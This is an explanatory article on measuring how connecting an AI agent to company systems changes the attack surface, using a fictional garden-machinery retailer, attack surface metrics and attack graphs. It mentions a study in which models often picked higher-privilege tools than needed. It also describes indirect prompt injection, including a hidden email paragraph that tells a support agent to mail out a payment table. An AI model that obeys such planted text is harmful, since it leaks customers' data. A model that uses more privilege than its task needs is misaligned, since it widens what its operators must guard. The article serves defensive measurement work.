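# Measuring how an AI agent changes an organization's attack surface

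## What changes when an agent is connected to existing systems

An AI agent is a language model connected to tools and data so that it can take actions as well as write text. Companies use agents to answer customers' emails, write software and sort security alerts. To do this work, an agent needs access to systems the company already runs, such as its mail, databases and cloud accounts. Each connection gives attackers another target. Some connections also make an existing mistake, such as an account with far more permissions than its owner needs, much easier to exploit. Measuring the change means comparing the same organization with and without the agent. The result depends heavily on what one counts and how one defines "without the agent".

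### The parts of an agent

The model at the centre only takes in text and produces text. Ordinary software around it turns some of that text into actions, in a loop. *SoK* (Dehghantanha, 2026), a survey of attacks on agents, describes the loop: the agent plans a step, selects a tool, executes it, updates the record of what has happened so far, and repeats until it reaches its goal or runs out of budget. The tools are functions that the software offers to the model (search this mailbox, run this query, send this message). Data sources are the emails, documents, web pages and database records whose text the tools bring back. Memory holds notes and past conversations between steps, and sometimes between sessions. Credentials are the passwords, keys and tokens that the agent uses to prove to other systems that it is allowed to act. Many agents reach their tools and data through the Model Context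 Protocol (MCP), a common standard. The Australian Signals Directorate's *Careful adoption of agentic AI services*, joint guidance that six national cyber agencies issued in May 2026, lists nearly the same parts.

Roughly speaking, the model determines how easily an outsider can manipulate the agent, and the tools and credentials determine how much damage follows. A team can replace the model or expand the credentials independently, so "the agent" may refer to different systems over time unless someone records which version had access to what. *AgentRiskBOM* (2026) proposes a file that works like a parts list, covering an agent's tools, data access, approvals, credentials and memory, so that reviewers can compare versions.

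### An example company

Brackwater, a fictional company with invented figures, sells garden machinery online. It has 200,000 customers and keeps their data in a database of 40 tables. Customers email a support address that accepts mail from anyone. Twelve support staff used to answer through a console that showed three of the tables (contact details, orders and deliveries), one customer at a time.

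Then an engineer built a support agent that reads the mailbox, queries the customer database and emails replies to whatever address the model puts in the recipient field. To get it working quickly, the engineer connected it through a personal database account that can read and write every table, including payment details. The account's broad access had done no visible harm for years. It is a legacy weakness, meaning a flaw or excessive permission that existed before anyone connected the agent.

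Microsoft (2026) reviews ten common misconfigurations in agents that companies build with its Copilot Studio product. It describes a simple help-desk agent that a support team member connects to a company database through an MCP tool and leaves open without any sign-in. That one agent has more than half of the ten problems. The list also includes agents that choose their email recipients while running, because an attacker who hijacks one can make it send internal data outside the company.

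Borrowed accounts also seem to be common. The Cloud Security Alliance's *More Than Two-Thirds of Organizations Cannot Clearly Distinguish AI Agent from Human* (2026) reports a survey of 228 IT and security professionals. Of these, 43% said their organizations run agents on shared service accounts, 31% said agents operate under a human user's identity, and 74% said agents often receive more access than necessary. Aembit, which sells access management for agents, paid for the survey and helped write the questionnaire, so I would not rely on the exact percentages. They are still decent evidence that Brackwater's engineer is not unusual.

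### How a stranger's email becomes an action

An attack surface is the set of ways an attacker can cause damage by sending data into a system or getting data out of it. *An Approach to Measuring A System's Attack Surface* (Manadhata, Tan and colleagues, 2007) gives a formal definition for ordinary software, which includes the program's routines that receive or send data, the channels an outsider can connect to, and stored items that an outsider can write and the program later reads. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) glossary defines it more loosely, as the points on a system's boundary where an attacker can try to get in, cause an effect or extract data. Brackwater's support mailbox is on the attack surface by either definition because anyone can put text into it, and so is its outgoing mail because data can leave that way.

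The mailbox was already part of the attack surface before the agent was connected, because an email could fool a member of staff or carry an infected attachment. Now the text of an email can also cause the agent to act on the database.

In indirect prompt injection, an attacker hides instructions in content that an agent reads, and the agent follows them. At Brackwater, a complaint about a late lawnmower might contain a paragraph in white type telling the agent to look up the payment table and mail it to an outside address. David C, in *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, published by the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, explains why this is hard to fix. In a database query, a developer can mark a user's input as data, and the database engine will never execute it as a command. A language model has no equivalent, because it receives everything as one run of text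 and predicts the next token (a word or piece of a word) regardless of who wrote what. Training and filters can make an injection less likely to work, but David C thinks it quite possible that nobody will ever remove the problem completely. David C therefore puts more weight on using ordinary software to limit what the system can do.

An older name for the underlying pattern is the confused deputy, a program with high privileges that a less privileged party tricks into acting for them. The name comes from Hardy's *The Confused Deputy*, which tells a nearly true story about a compiler at the timesharing company Tymshare. The compiler had permission to write in its own directory, which held its usage statistics and the company's billing file. Users could choose where the compiler wrote its debugging output, and when one user gave the name of the billing file, the compiler overwrote it. Hardy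 attributes the failure to the compiler having authority from two sources, its own and its user's, with no way to keep them apart.

Brackwater's agent is in the same position when it uses the engineer's permissions to carry out a stranger's request. Hardy's compiler could be fixed by making it specify which authority it was using for each file. David C calls language models inherently confusable because no such fix removes the confusion. David C also repeats a rule from an online discussion between Simon Willison and Baibhav Bista: when a model processes text from some party, its privileges should drop to that party's. Under this rule, Brackwater's agent would respond to a customer's email with permission to look up that customer's orders and nothing else, provided it could establish who sent the email.

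An agent has the permissions of its acting identity, the account under which it does something, which may not be the account of the person asking. When a Brackwater customer writes in, the acting identity is the engineer's. Microsoft's documentation describes the same arrangement in Copilot Studio, where an agent can run on its maker's credentials and so give users information that only the maker's account may access. Administrators can forbid this, after which every user has to sign in personally. According to the documentation, agents that run on a schedule or in the background then fail because nobody is there to sign in. An agent that answers incoming mail runs in the background, and the people writing to Brackwater's agent have no database accounts anyway. Brackwater therefore cannot switch to the identity of the person asking. It has to create an account for the agent and decide what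 that account may do.

The standard safeguard is least privilege, which means giving an account only the permissions its task needs. Those permissions are fairly easy to work out for a support agent, which would need only read access to three tables, but harder for agents with open-ended jobs. The NIST draft *Accelerating the Adoption of Software and AI Agent Identity and Authorization* (Booth, Fisher and colleagues, 2026) asks the public how to establish least privilege when nobody can fully predict which actions an agent will need. The permissions an agent ends up with determine its blast radius, which is everything an attacker could reach or damage after taking over that agent alone.

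### Exposure, vulnerability and risk

People use "exposure," "vulnerability" and "risk" almost interchangeably, which distorts measurements. Exposure is what an attacker can reach, whether or not anything there is broken. A vulnerability is a particular flaw that lets an attack work. Risk combines the chance of a harmful event with the harm it does. Manadhata and colleagues note that a program with a large attack surface may still have few vulnerabilities. On their account, a larger surface indicates that an attacker will need less effort to exploit whatever flaws exist and will do more damage with them. They meant their metric for comparing similar systems, such as two versions of one program, not as an absolute grade.

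At Brackwater, the link from the mailbox to the database is an exposure, and the model's tendency to follow instructions it finds in an email is a vulnerability. The risk combines the chance that somebody uses the two together within a given period, such as a year, with the harm that would do to the company. A more resistant model would reduce only the vulnerability, while blocking email to outside addresses that have no open support case would reduce only the exposure.

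### Added exposure and the choice of baseline

The baseline is the same organization, with the same assets, attackers and period, measured without the agent. Added exposure is the measured value with the agent minus the value at baseline:

$$\Delta E = E_{\text{with}}(A, T, P) - E_{\text{without}}(A, T, P)$$

Here $A$ stands for the assets, $T$ for the attackers and $P$ for the period, and all three must be the same on both sides of the comparison. If Brackwater opened a loyalty programme in the month it launched the agent, the programme's new tables would raise the "after" figure regardless of the agent. Comparing a month of incidents before the launch with a year of incidents after it would be just as misleading.

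Of the three, attackers are the easiest to get wrong, because they have AI too and are improving. A company that compares its incidents in 2024 with those in 2026 will blame its own agent for some of that improvement. Other studies model how AI changes the risk from attackers. *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (2025) starts from attackers who make no significant use of AI and defines "marginal risk" as the risk added when all of them use it fully. Its companion, *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (2025), also sets a baseline before estimating the uplift, with experts judging how far a given level of AI performance shifts each factor. This approach also works well for measuring the effect of connecting an agent, but the numbers don't transfer, because those studies change the attacker and hold the target constant, whereas connecting an agent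 changes the target.

The added exposure also depends on the attacker. A thief with the engineer's password could already reach all 40 tables before the agent existed, so the agent adds none. For a stranger with only an email address, nearly all of the access is new. Dehghantanha separates five classes of adversary: unprivileged outsiders, people who control content the agent reads, attackers in the software supply chain, insiders, and whoever has taken over a service the agent relies on. A single figure for added exposure across all five is not very informative.

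Measuring the change also requires a baseline without the agent. A person or another program usually did the work before, and attackers could exploit that too. A persuasive email can get a support worker to give away data, and a script that reports delivery status by order number can reveal deliveries to a person who guesses the numbers. The table uses invented figures for Brackwater, treats the stranger as the attacker, and counts the database tables from which one successful email could extract data.

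| Who answered the mailbox before | Tables within reach before | Tables within reach with the agent | Added exposure |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Nobody (a new service) | 0 | 40 | 40 |
| A delivery-status script | 1 | 40 | 39 |
| Support staff with the console | 3 | 40 | 37 |

Brackwater had staff, so 37 is the right figure. The figure in the first row is easier to produce because it requires no study of how things used to work, and it follows from the usual modelling convention. *The Security Cost of Intelligence* (Choi, 2026), a theoretical model of how far firms should deploy AI, treats all non-AI risk as fixed and separable, so a firm with no AI has zero incremental breach probability. This assumption is reasonable for isolating a mechanism in a theoretical model. In a real company, however, it attributes to the agent exposure that already existed through people or scripts, and the risks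 are often not separable, as the engineer's account shows.

Suppose Brackwater moves the agent to an account that can only read the three support tables. The stranger can then reach 3 tables instead of 40. The other 37 tables are amplification, the part of the added exposure that disappears if the company fixes the legacy weakness and keeps the agent. How much added exposure remains depends on the unit of measurement, which has to fit the harm the company cares about. Counted in tables, none remains, because the staff the agent replaced could reach the same three. Counted in customer records per successful email, the added exposure is still enormous, because the agent could return all 200,000 customers in one query, while a support worker looks up one customer at a time and would probably balk at a request for everybody's address.

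### What there is to estimate

Even a well-chosen count of tables or records doesn't show whether the email would work or what the company would lose. Methods for measuring the change therefore cover three quantities: what is reachable, how likely an attack is to succeed, and how much the organization loses if it does. Counts of entry points, exit points and privileges estimate what is reachable, as do attack graphs, which map the known chains of steps from an attacker's starting position to an asset. Red-team tests estimate how likely an attack is to succeed by measuring the attack success rate, which is the share of test attacks that reach their stated goal. Attack trees and severity scores rely more on structured judgement. Incident records and insurers' loss models estimate the loss from a successful attack, and auditors check whether the evidence behind any of these figures is sound.

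Multiplying the yearly probability or frequency of a harmful event by its average cost gives the expected annual loss. The two factors are seldom independent, and here Choi's model is useful. It writes the expected security loss from deploying AI as

$$\frac{\alpha}{\alpha + d} \cdot \lambda \alpha \theta$$

where $\alpha$ is how widely the firm deploys the AI, $d$ is its security spending, $\lambda$ is how badly a breach hurts, and $\theta$ is the capability of the AI. In this model $\theta$ also stands for the access and authority that come with capability when controls are weak. The first fraction is the probability of a breach and the rest is the damage. Since $\alpha$ appears in both, wider deployment counts twice. With $d = 1$, going from $\alpha = 1$ to $\alpha = 2$ raises the probability from 1/2 to 2/3 and doubles the damage, so the expected loss grows by a factor of about 2.7. The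 exact shape of the formula is an assumption, with no breach data behind it. Still, a company that connects its agent to a second set of systems and updates only the cost estimate will probably come out too low.

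## Counting entry points, exit points and privileges

Reach is easier to estimate than the chance of a successful attack or the loss from one, because it can be estimated from an inventory without carrying out attacks. The best-known way to turn such an inventory into a number is the attack surface metric that Pratyusa Manadhata and Jeannette Wing developed at Carnegie Mellon University for mail servers and similar software. The journal version is *An Attack Surface Metric* (2011). The metric's definitions extend to AI agents fairly easily, but its weights and its assumption that one can determine a program's behaviour from its code are harder to apply.

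### Howard's count for Windows

The idea goes back to Michael Howard of Microsoft, who listed 17 features of Windows that give attackers an opportunity, such as open network sockets, services with administrator rights and enabled guest accounts. *Measuring Relative Attack Surfaces*, by Howard, Pincus and Wing, added three more and showed how to calculate a score. Every instance of a feature on a running machine adds a weight to the total. An open socket adds 1.0, and a service adds 0.4, plus 0.8 if it starts by default and 0.9 if it runs as administrator. Windows NT 4.0 with its web server scored 598.3 in the default configuration and 395.4 after the researchers applied Microsoft's security checklist. Machines locked down this way had also escaped the Code Red worm, which fits the lower score, though it is a single case.

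Howard and colleagues warn against reading much into the total. Adding the number of sockets to the number of user accounts mixes units, so a system with many sockets and no weak accounts can get the same total as one with few sockets and many weak accounts. They also call it a big mistake to compare a score for Windows with one for Linux, since the relevant features and the threats differ. They advise comparing configurations of the same system, one feature at a time. Comparing a company with and without its agent is roughly that kind of comparison.

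### What the metric counts

Howard's list depended on an expert's knowledge of past attacks on Windows. Manadhata and colleagues replaced it with definitions that apply to any program. These definitions start from the program's methods (its individual routines) and the users, other systems and stored data around it.

An entry point is a method that receives data from outside the program. The data arrives directly when a user or another system calls the method with input, or when the method reads stored data or gets a reply from a system it called. It arrives indirectly when another method passes it on. An exit point is a method that sends data out, directly or indirectly. The metric also counts channels, such as network sockets, and untrusted data items, which are stored files or records that both the program and outsiders can use.

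A plain count of these resources would treat a method with full control of the machine like one that can barely do anything. The metric therefore weights each resource by a ratio:

$$\text{contribution} = \frac{\text{damage potential}}{\text{effort}}$$

For a method, damage potential is the privilege it runs with, because an attacker who takes over the method gains that privilege. Effort is the level of access the attacker must first acquire in order to use it. Channels get their damage potential from their protocol and data items from their type, and for both, effort again means access rights. The result is three sums, one each for the set of methods $M$, channels $C$ and untrusted data items $I$:

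$$\left\langle \sum_{m \in M} \frac{d(m)}{e(m)},\ \ \sum_{c \in C} \frac{d(c)}{e(c)},\ \ \sum_{i \in I} \frac{d(i)}{e(i)} \right\rangle$$

Here $d$ is damage potential and $e$ is effort. Keeping the sums separate avoids part of the problem with Howard's total, because nobody has to decide how many sockets count as much as one file.

### A worked calculation

Manadhata and colleagues compared Cyrus and Courier, two programs that let people read email from a server. All of Cyrus's methods run under one account that can open every user's mail. The researchers gave this account a privilege value of 4, on a scale where an ordinary user has 3 and full control of the machine is 5. The method score for Cyrus is then calculated as follows.

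| Access the attacker needs | Entry and exit points | Privilege ÷ effort | Contribution |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| None | 40 | 4 ÷ 1 | 160.00 |
| Anonymous user | 35 | 4 ÷ 1 | 140.00 |
| Logged-in user | 35 | 4 ÷ 3 | 46.67 |
| Administrator | 37 | 4 ÷ 4 | 37.00 |
| Total | 147 | | 383.67 |

The published figure is 383.60, and the difference is due to rounding. About half of the entry and exit points are open to people without their own account, and these contribute 300 to the total of 384.

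For Courier, the printed inputs are 56 points with full control and no login, 31 with full control behind a login, and 142 with a user's privilege behind a login. These give 280 + 51.67 + 142 = 473.67, but the total in the 2007 report is 522.00. The error doesn't affect the ranking, since Courier scores higher either way. Courier also has the higher data score (72.13 against 66.50), but Cyrus has the higher channel score (3.25 against 2.25), so there is no overall winner. An administrator who mainly fears somebody taking control of the machine should prefer Cyrus, and one who worries about open channels should prefer Courier.

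### Weights that reverse a ranking

The values assigned to privilege and access levels are a matter of judgement, so Manadhata and colleagues tested how much the scores of two file-transfer servers, ProFTPD and Wu-FTPD, changed when they varied the gap between one level and the next. With a gap of 2 between privilege levels and 17 between access levels, ProFTPD scored 349.7 and Wu-FTPD 444.6. With a gap of 17 between privilege levels and 6 between access levels, ProFTPD had the higher score, 1785.3 to Wu-FTPD's 1672.1.

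The reversal comes from the value given to a middle-ranking account, which is 5 in the first setting and 20 in the second. In the printed inputs, ProFTPD has 29 entry and exit points that run under that account and need only the easiest level of access, so the contribution from these points alone rises from 145 to 580. Wu-FTPD has 55 easily reached points at the lowest privilege level, which is worth 3 in both settings, so their contribution stays at 165.

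The mail server comparison was less sensitive to the weights. Courier scored higher for almost any choice because it has many more methods. The researchers recommend medium gaps for privilege (3 to 14) and medium or large gaps for access, so that both attributes influence the result. This is sensible, but it doesn't determine which file-transfer server is safer. A company using the metric should at least choose its weights before it measures anything, then try a few others.

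### How far anyone has validated it

Manadhata and colleagues surveyed 20 experienced system administrators as one of two tests of the method's steps. Of these, 95% agreed that methods and channels belong in the measure, and 85% agreed that data does. Only 70% agreed that the ratio of damage to effort indicates how likely attackers are to use a resource, and 20% disagreed. Opinions on channel protocol and data type were inconclusive, and some administrators argued that a channel is only as dangerous as the methods behind it.

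The other test used 110 Microsoft security bulletins from January 2004 to February 2006, which yielded 202 observations. Every observation involved a method, 170 a channel and 108 a data item. Vulnerabilities in more privileged methods had higher severity ratings, and those that required more access had lower ones. However, Microsoft bases these ratings on an attack's impact and difficulty, so the result mostly shows that privilege and access are decent proxies for Microsoft's judgement. It doesn't show that attackers succeed more often against systems with high scores. The researchers acknowledged that they had not validated any score against real attacks.

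The Sasser worm provides looser supporting evidence. It spread through a Windows interface that anyone could reach in Windows 2000 and XP, but it did not affect Windows Server 2003, where Microsoft had restricted the interface to local administrators. Manadhata, Kaynar and Wing also prove in *A Formal Model of the Attack Surface of a Software System* that, for the same attacker, a larger surface leads to more potential attacks, though the proof does not show how many of them would work.

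The inventory can also be incomplete. In *A Grounded Theory Based Approach to Characterize Software Attack Surfaces*, Moshtari, Okutan and Mirakhorli (2021) read 1,444 published vulnerability reports and weakness descriptions and noted where attackers got in, what they targeted and how they reached it. They found 254 components that earlier models lacked. Earlier work had covered only 6.7% of the components they identified in source code. Many of the missing components would probably fit the broad definition of an entry point, but the person doing the inventory still has to think of them.

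### From mail servers to business software

In *Measuring the Attack Surfaces of Enterprise Software*, Manadhata, Karabulut and Wing had to change the metric to apply it to a core service of SAP's NetWeaver business software platform. All the code there runs with the same privilege, so privilege could not distinguish one method from another. The researchers instead used the source of a method's input, with weights from the severity ratings in SAP's own threat analysis: 35 for each input parameter, 18 for stored data and 1 for data from another system. They set effort at 1 for public interfaces and 18 for internal ones.

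In their example, a method with two input parameters that also calls three methods of another system has a damage potential of 2 × 35 + 3 × 1 = 73. The method adds 73 to the total if it is public and 73/18, or about 4, if it is internal. Three successive versions of the service scored 4,649, 4,687 and 5,298. In the last version, the developers made one public interface internal, which alone would have lowered the score, but the features they added raised it by more.

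*Measuring the Attack Surfaces of SAP Business Applications* (2008), a longer account of the same work, describes how a developer can add an interface method without having to measure the whole system again. The tool traces everything the new method calls and scores only the increase. This increase is a small-scale example of added exposure, because everything else stays the same.

### The count for Brackwater

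The fictional company Brackwater can make the same kind of count by hand, using weights invented for this example. Suppose it gives the agent's account a privilege value of 4. It sets effort at 3 for access that only support staff have, and at 1 for access open to anyone who can send an email.

Before the launch, the two relevant methods query the customer database and send email. Only staff can reach them, so each scores 4/3. The agent lets anyone who sends an email reach both, and it adds a third method that fetches incoming mail and passes the text to the model. Manadhata and colleagues count a method once for each combination of privilege and access level, so the two staff entries stay in the table and the agent adds three more.

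| Method | Who can reach it | Before | After |
|---|---|---:|---:|
| Query the database | Staff | 1.33 | 1.33 |
| Send email | Staff | 1.33 | 1.33 |
| Query the database | Any sender | – | 4.00 |
| Send email | Any sender | – | 4.00 |
| Read incoming mail | Any sender | – | 4.00 |
| Total | | 2.67 | 14.67 |

The added exposure is 12, of which 4 comes from the new mail-reading method and 8 from old methods that now take less effort to reach. A review of only the new components would have missed two thirds of the increase.

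Strictly speaking, the staff entries should have a lower privilege value, because the staff console showed only three of the 40 tables. Lowering it would not change the added exposure, because staff still have the console after the launch and its score cancels out. It would change the ratio, as would changing the staff effort value. Raising staff effort from 3 to 10 leaves the added exposure at 12 but turns a 5.5-fold increase into a 16-fold one. Brackwater should therefore report the difference rather than a percentage.

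The other two sums hardly change. Mail arrives through the same channel as before. The delivery notes that customers type into their orders are untrusted data items, but the console already read them. The data score stays the same even though the console only displayed the notes, while the agent can follow instructions in them.

### Text that works as a command

Any text an agent reads can act as an instruction. The 2007 definition of an entry point covers this fairly well, because it includes methods that call another system and receive an answer. *Backtracking Agent Applications Security Incidents* (2026), which traces attacks on agents back to their origin, defines the entry point as the call to another program whose return value contained the malicious data. It identifies that call by name, file and line number.

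The old weights suit agents less well. SAP's scheme gave data from other systems a value of 1, the lowest on its scale, but for agents this is the route that researchers write about most. *A Survey on Agentic Security* (2025) sorts published attacks by how they reach the agent and counts 24 papers on responses from tools and other programs, followed by 17 on documents that the agent retrieves from a knowledge base. These counts measure research interest and are weak evidence of how often attackers use a route. Even so, a company that copied SAP's weights would give the lowest value to a route with many demonstrated attacks.

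Indirect entry points are a bigger difficulty. Manadhata and colleagues found no tool to trace them automatically, so they left most of them out and accepted that their scores were too low. The omission matters more with an agent, because once the model has read an outsider's words, they can influence how it uses a tool that never handles outside data itself. The Brackwater count therefore treats the query and send methods as open to any sender. This assumes the model offers no resistance, which is reasonable for measuring reach but would be far too pessimistic for estimating how often attacks succeed.

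### Behaviour that the code does not fix

The SAP tool works because a program's source code determines which methods can call which others. An agent can call only the tools on its list, but the model selects which of them to use. *Does Showing Agents the Privilege of Their Tools Reduce Over-Privileged Tool Selection?* (2026) cites an earlier benchmark, ToolPrivBench, in which models often picked a high-privilege tool when a lower-privilege one would have been enough, and did so more often after a temporary error. Two agents with the same tools and scores can therefore use their privileges quite differently.

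*Beyond Maliciousness* (Pandey, Singh and colleagues, 2026) profiled 6,309 agent skills from two online marketplaces and found a wide gap between what they could do and what they did when tested. A skill is a folder of written instructions, often with scripts, that an agent loads and follows with whatever permissions it already has. The researchers used a language model to look for evidence of what each skill could do, then ran nearly all the skills in an isolated environment. Half could run commands on the computer, but only about one in twelve did so when tested. A single run uses few of a skill's capabilities, so the test figure is a lower bound, while the figure from reading the files includes behaviour that may never happen.

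Measurements can also vary between runs when a language model makes them. Across 89 repeat scans, the verdict on whether a skill was malicious matched the first scan's verdict 84% of the time. Dehghantanha also lists non-determinism among the pitfalls of agent metrics. Anyone who uses a model to compile the inventory should run it several times before treating a small change in the score as real.

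A company also can't rely on what an add-on declares about itself. Pandey and colleagues could read the headers of 6,061 skills. Only 770 of these listed any tools, and 59% of those 770 understated what the skill could do. The agent may use the listed tools without asking, but the list doesn't restrict it to them.

Counts also go out of date quickly. *Exposed by Design* (2026) surveyed servers on the open internet that connect agents to tools through MCP, and 41.6% of those it had confirmed were gone about 72 hours later. Of the servers it tested, 91.8% had no OAuth sign-in, the usual standard for granting one program access to another. Unless such a server has some other check, everything on it has an effort value of 1.

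### Smaller surfaces that are no safer

Several recent proposals adapt the weighted sum to agents by counting tools or permissions. *Empirical Evaluation of Task-Based Permission Scoping Architecture for AI Agents* (2026) sorts 15 permissions into tiers worth 3, 2 and 1 points, so an agent with all of them scores 31. It then reports what share of the weighted surface a safeguard removes, and makes the hard-to-defend inference that removing 85% "has effectively closed 85% of the cyber security risk".

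The best evidence against it comes from Iyer and Babu (2026), in *Capability Minimization as a Safety Primitive*. They count the risky tools visible to an agent at each step, and also compute a weighted count in which tools that make reversible changes count as 1 and tools with irreversible or outside effects count as 4. Their test agent was a simple program that follows any injected instruction if the tool named in it is visible, so the results measure exposure separately from a model's resistance to injection.

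| How the agent's tools are selected | Risky tools visible per step | Weighted score | Injections that succeed |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| All tools shown | 26.00 | 95.00 | 100% |
| Ten best keyword matches | 2.66 | 7.77 | 100% |
| Only tools usable at this step | 1.51 | 4.74 | 75% |
| Only the next tool the task needs | 0.20 | 0.45 | 25% |
| The same, with authorization required | 0.18 | 0.34 | 0% |

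Keyword matching removed 92% of the weighted surface but stopped none of the attacks, because an attacker needs only one suitable tool. The count is nearly the same in the last two rows, yet the success rate falls from 25% to zero because the final method withholds a risky tool until a trusted step has authorized its use, for instance by confirming the recipient of an email. Seven commercial and open models showed the same drop. Iyer and Babu state that the protection fails if an attacker's text can forge the authorization.

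Sums can also mislead in the opposite direction. *Recursive Governance* (2026), a framework for ranking a company's agents by risk, gives read-only access to internal data a weight of 0.5 and irreversible actions such as wire transfers a weight of 5. In a plain sum, an agent that reads 40 internal sources would score the same as one that has four ways to move money. The framework therefore caps how much the number of tools can add to the score. The cap is reasonable for ranking agents, but it would also hide some of the increase when a company connects another system to an agent that already has many tools.

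A lower score sometimes means less protection. Pendleton, Garcia-Lebron and Xu (2016) point out in *A Survey on Security Metrics* that uninstalling security software reduces the attack surface. At Brackwater, installing a filter that scans incoming mail for hidden instructions would raise the score, because the filter would be one more method that takes input from any sender. One alternative is to count only the part of the surface that attackers have used. Pendleton and colleagues consider this useful for studying past incidents but doubtful as a guide to the future, since attackers may turn to parts they have ignored. This count would also be zero for a newly connected agent with no history.

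A sum also leaves out how tools combine. *A Formal Security Framework for MCP-Based AI Agents* (2026) lists four attack surfaces: the tools' interfaces, the connection, the server, and a fourth that exists only when several tools, servers or agents work together. Pandey and colleagues found 628 skills that combined access to private data, exposure to untrusted content and a way to send data out. Together these make theft possible, although the researchers observed no leaks. Brackwater's agent has the same combination. If the company split mail reading, database queries and email sending among three programs with the same privileges and access levels but no way to pass data to one another, the score would still be 14.67, even though a stranger's email could no longer get the payment table sent out. To capture that difference, a measure has to follow the steps from one system to the next.

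## Mapping new attack paths through existing systems

An attack graph shows how an attacker could move from one system to the next. Its nodes are accounts, machines and resources, its edges are the steps an attacker could take between them, and an attack path is a chain of edges from a starting position to an asset. To measure an agent's effect, an organization can build the graph with and without the agent, then compare what an attacker can reach in each.

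### From attack templates to BloodHound

*A Graph-Based System for Network-Vulnerability Analysis* (Phillips and Swiler, 1998) describes a method for mapping attack paths. It needs three inputs: attack templates, which describe generic steps and the conditions each step requires; a configuration file, which describes the network; and an attacker profile, which lists the attacker's skills, tools and physical access. The program starts from a goal, looks for templates that end there, and works backwards until it reaches something the attacker already has.

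In their example, the attacker wants a user's access to machine M. One template applies because the user has set up M to accept logins from machines A and B without a password. Another template gives full control of a machine to anyone who can sit down at it with a boot CD. The attacker has the CD and can get to B, so they can take full control of B, use the user's account there, and log in to M. A scanner that checked only M might report the trusted login, but it would miss that the attacker can take over B with the CD.

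Phillips and Swiler had not yet tried this on a network of realistic size. Each of their nodes stood for a whole state of the attack, including everything the attacker had changed so far, and the number of possible states can grow exponentially with the size of the network. *MulVAL* (Ou, Govindavajhala and Appel, 2005) avoided this growth by assuming monotonicity, which means that an attacker never loses one privilege by gaining another. Every conclusion the program derives then stays true, so it has to derive each one only once. MulVAL analysed a simulated network of 2,000 machines in about 16 seconds.

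MulVAL represents the network as facts, mostly from scanners, and the attacker's options as rules. Under one rule, roughly, if a network program has a flaw that lets outsiders take it over and the attacker can connect to it, the attacker can run code with that program's privileges. Because the rules cover general methods of attack, 393 lines were enough, and a newly reported flaw usually requires only a new fact.

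Ou and colleagues also ran MulVAL on part of a real network with 700 users. The scanner found four flaws on the users' workstations, but only one gave an outsider a path to the users' files. The other three required an attacker who was already logged in, and only trusted users could log in. The administrators patched the flaw that exposed the files to outsiders and could leave the other three, whose patches would have required a restart. *Automating Attack Graph Construction for Agentic Pentesting* (2026) still uses MulVAL as its reasoning engine.

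The attackers MulVAL models advance mostly through software flaws, but an intruder can also get a long way using permissions that work as intended. BloodHound, a free tool, maps these permissions in Active Directory, Microsoft's system for managing accounts and access on Windows networks. Its nodes are accounts, computers and groups. An edge might mean that a group administers a computer, or that an administrator is signed in on it and has left credentials there to steal. The abstract of *Six Degrees of Domain Admin*, the 2016 DEF CON talk that presented BloodHound, describes the routine the tool was meant to replace, in which an attacker gathers credentials, sees which machines they open, moves on and repeats. Robbins, in *How Graphs Changed The Way Hackers Attack*, says the tool finds in seconds what used to take days or weeks. Robbins is one of its creators, but the speed is plausible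 because the graph database can return the shortest path between two nodes in a single query.

The same database can find chokepoints, the nodes that many of the shortest paths run through. In *Thinking in Graphs*, Dos Santos (2026) loaded an invented company network into a database of this kind. Three findings that looked only moderately serious on their own lay on a path to full control of the network, and the chokepoint query identified two steps where a defender could best break the chain. This was a single run on made-up data, so it illustrates the queries but provides little evidence of how well they work in practice.

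### Building the graph twice

Phillips and Swiler already proposed testing a defence by changing the configuration file and running the analysis again. The same approach works for an agent:

1. Take one snapshot of the accounts, permissions and connections. Choose the critical assets and the attacker's starting positions.
2. Build the graph without the agent, including the people or scripts that did its work before.
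3. For each starting position and asset, record whether a path exists, how many steps the shortest one has, and how likely the most promising one is to succeed.
4. Add the agent, the content it reads, its tools and its acting identity. Connect them to the existing nodes, and delete anything the launch replaced, such as a retired script.
5. Run the same queries again. List every pair that has gained a path, or whose path has become shorter or more likely to succeed.

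Both graphs should come from the same snapshot because real networks change by the hour. *Practical Graph Optimisation and AI-Driven Models for Active Directory Security Hardening* (Ngo, 2026) gives the example of an administrator signing in to an ordinary computer, which creates a new path.

Both runs also have to use the same version of the mapping tool. *BloodHound 1.3* (Robbins, 2017) announced several new types of edge for permissions over accounts and other directory objects. According to SpecterOps (2025), the company that develops BloodHound, the tool has since expanded from Active Directory to Microsoft's cloud directory and the links between the two. Each expansion reveals paths that attackers could already have used, so a company that upgraded the tool between runs would overestimate the exposure added by the agent.

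If the agent is already running, the company can start from its current attack graph, remove the agent and restore whatever it replaced. In *AI-Based Vulnerability Assessment Capability and Cyber Attack Graph Analysis*, Herttuainen, Hellsten and colleagues (2026) did something similar with computers. They reconstructed the network involved in the 2015 attack on Ukraine's power grid, made one machine at a time impossible to exploit, and measured how far the expected damage fell.

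Older tools need new terms before they can represent an agent. *ATAG* (Gandhi, Shukla and colleagues, 2025) adds facts to MulVAL for which agents take outside input, which tools each one has, how agents pass data to one another and which external systems they contact. Two rules written for this example are enough for Brackwater. In these rules, `:-` means "if" and a comma means "and".

```
controls(Attacker, Agent) :-
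    canWrite(Attacker, Source), reads(Agent, Source),
    injectable(Agent).

steals(Attacker, Table) :-
    controls(Attacker, Agent), actsAs(Agent, Account),
    canRead(Account, Table), sendsOutside(Agent).
```

The program combines several facts, including that a stranger can write to the support mailbox and that the agent reads it and acts as the engineer, to conclude that a stranger can steal the payment table. If any one of these facts is missing, the conclusion no longer follows. Splitting the agent into three separate programs left the weighted sum of entry and exit points unchanged, but it removes the path here because none of the three would satisfy both rules on its own.

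Gandhi and colleagues tested their extension on a trip planner and an automatic email responder, and the extension produced graphs of the multi-step attacks they had carried out. This shows that it can represent known attacks, but is weaker evidence that it would find unknown ones. They also had to start their own database of language model vulnerabilities because no standard one existed.

The `injectable` fact is cruder than a fact about an ordinary software flaw, which a patch can remove. *Bounded Agents* (Muruaga, 2026) cites a public competition in which all 13 leading models followed injected instructions at least some of the time. For now, a cautious analyst would treat the fact as true for every agent and use the probabilities to represent differences between models.

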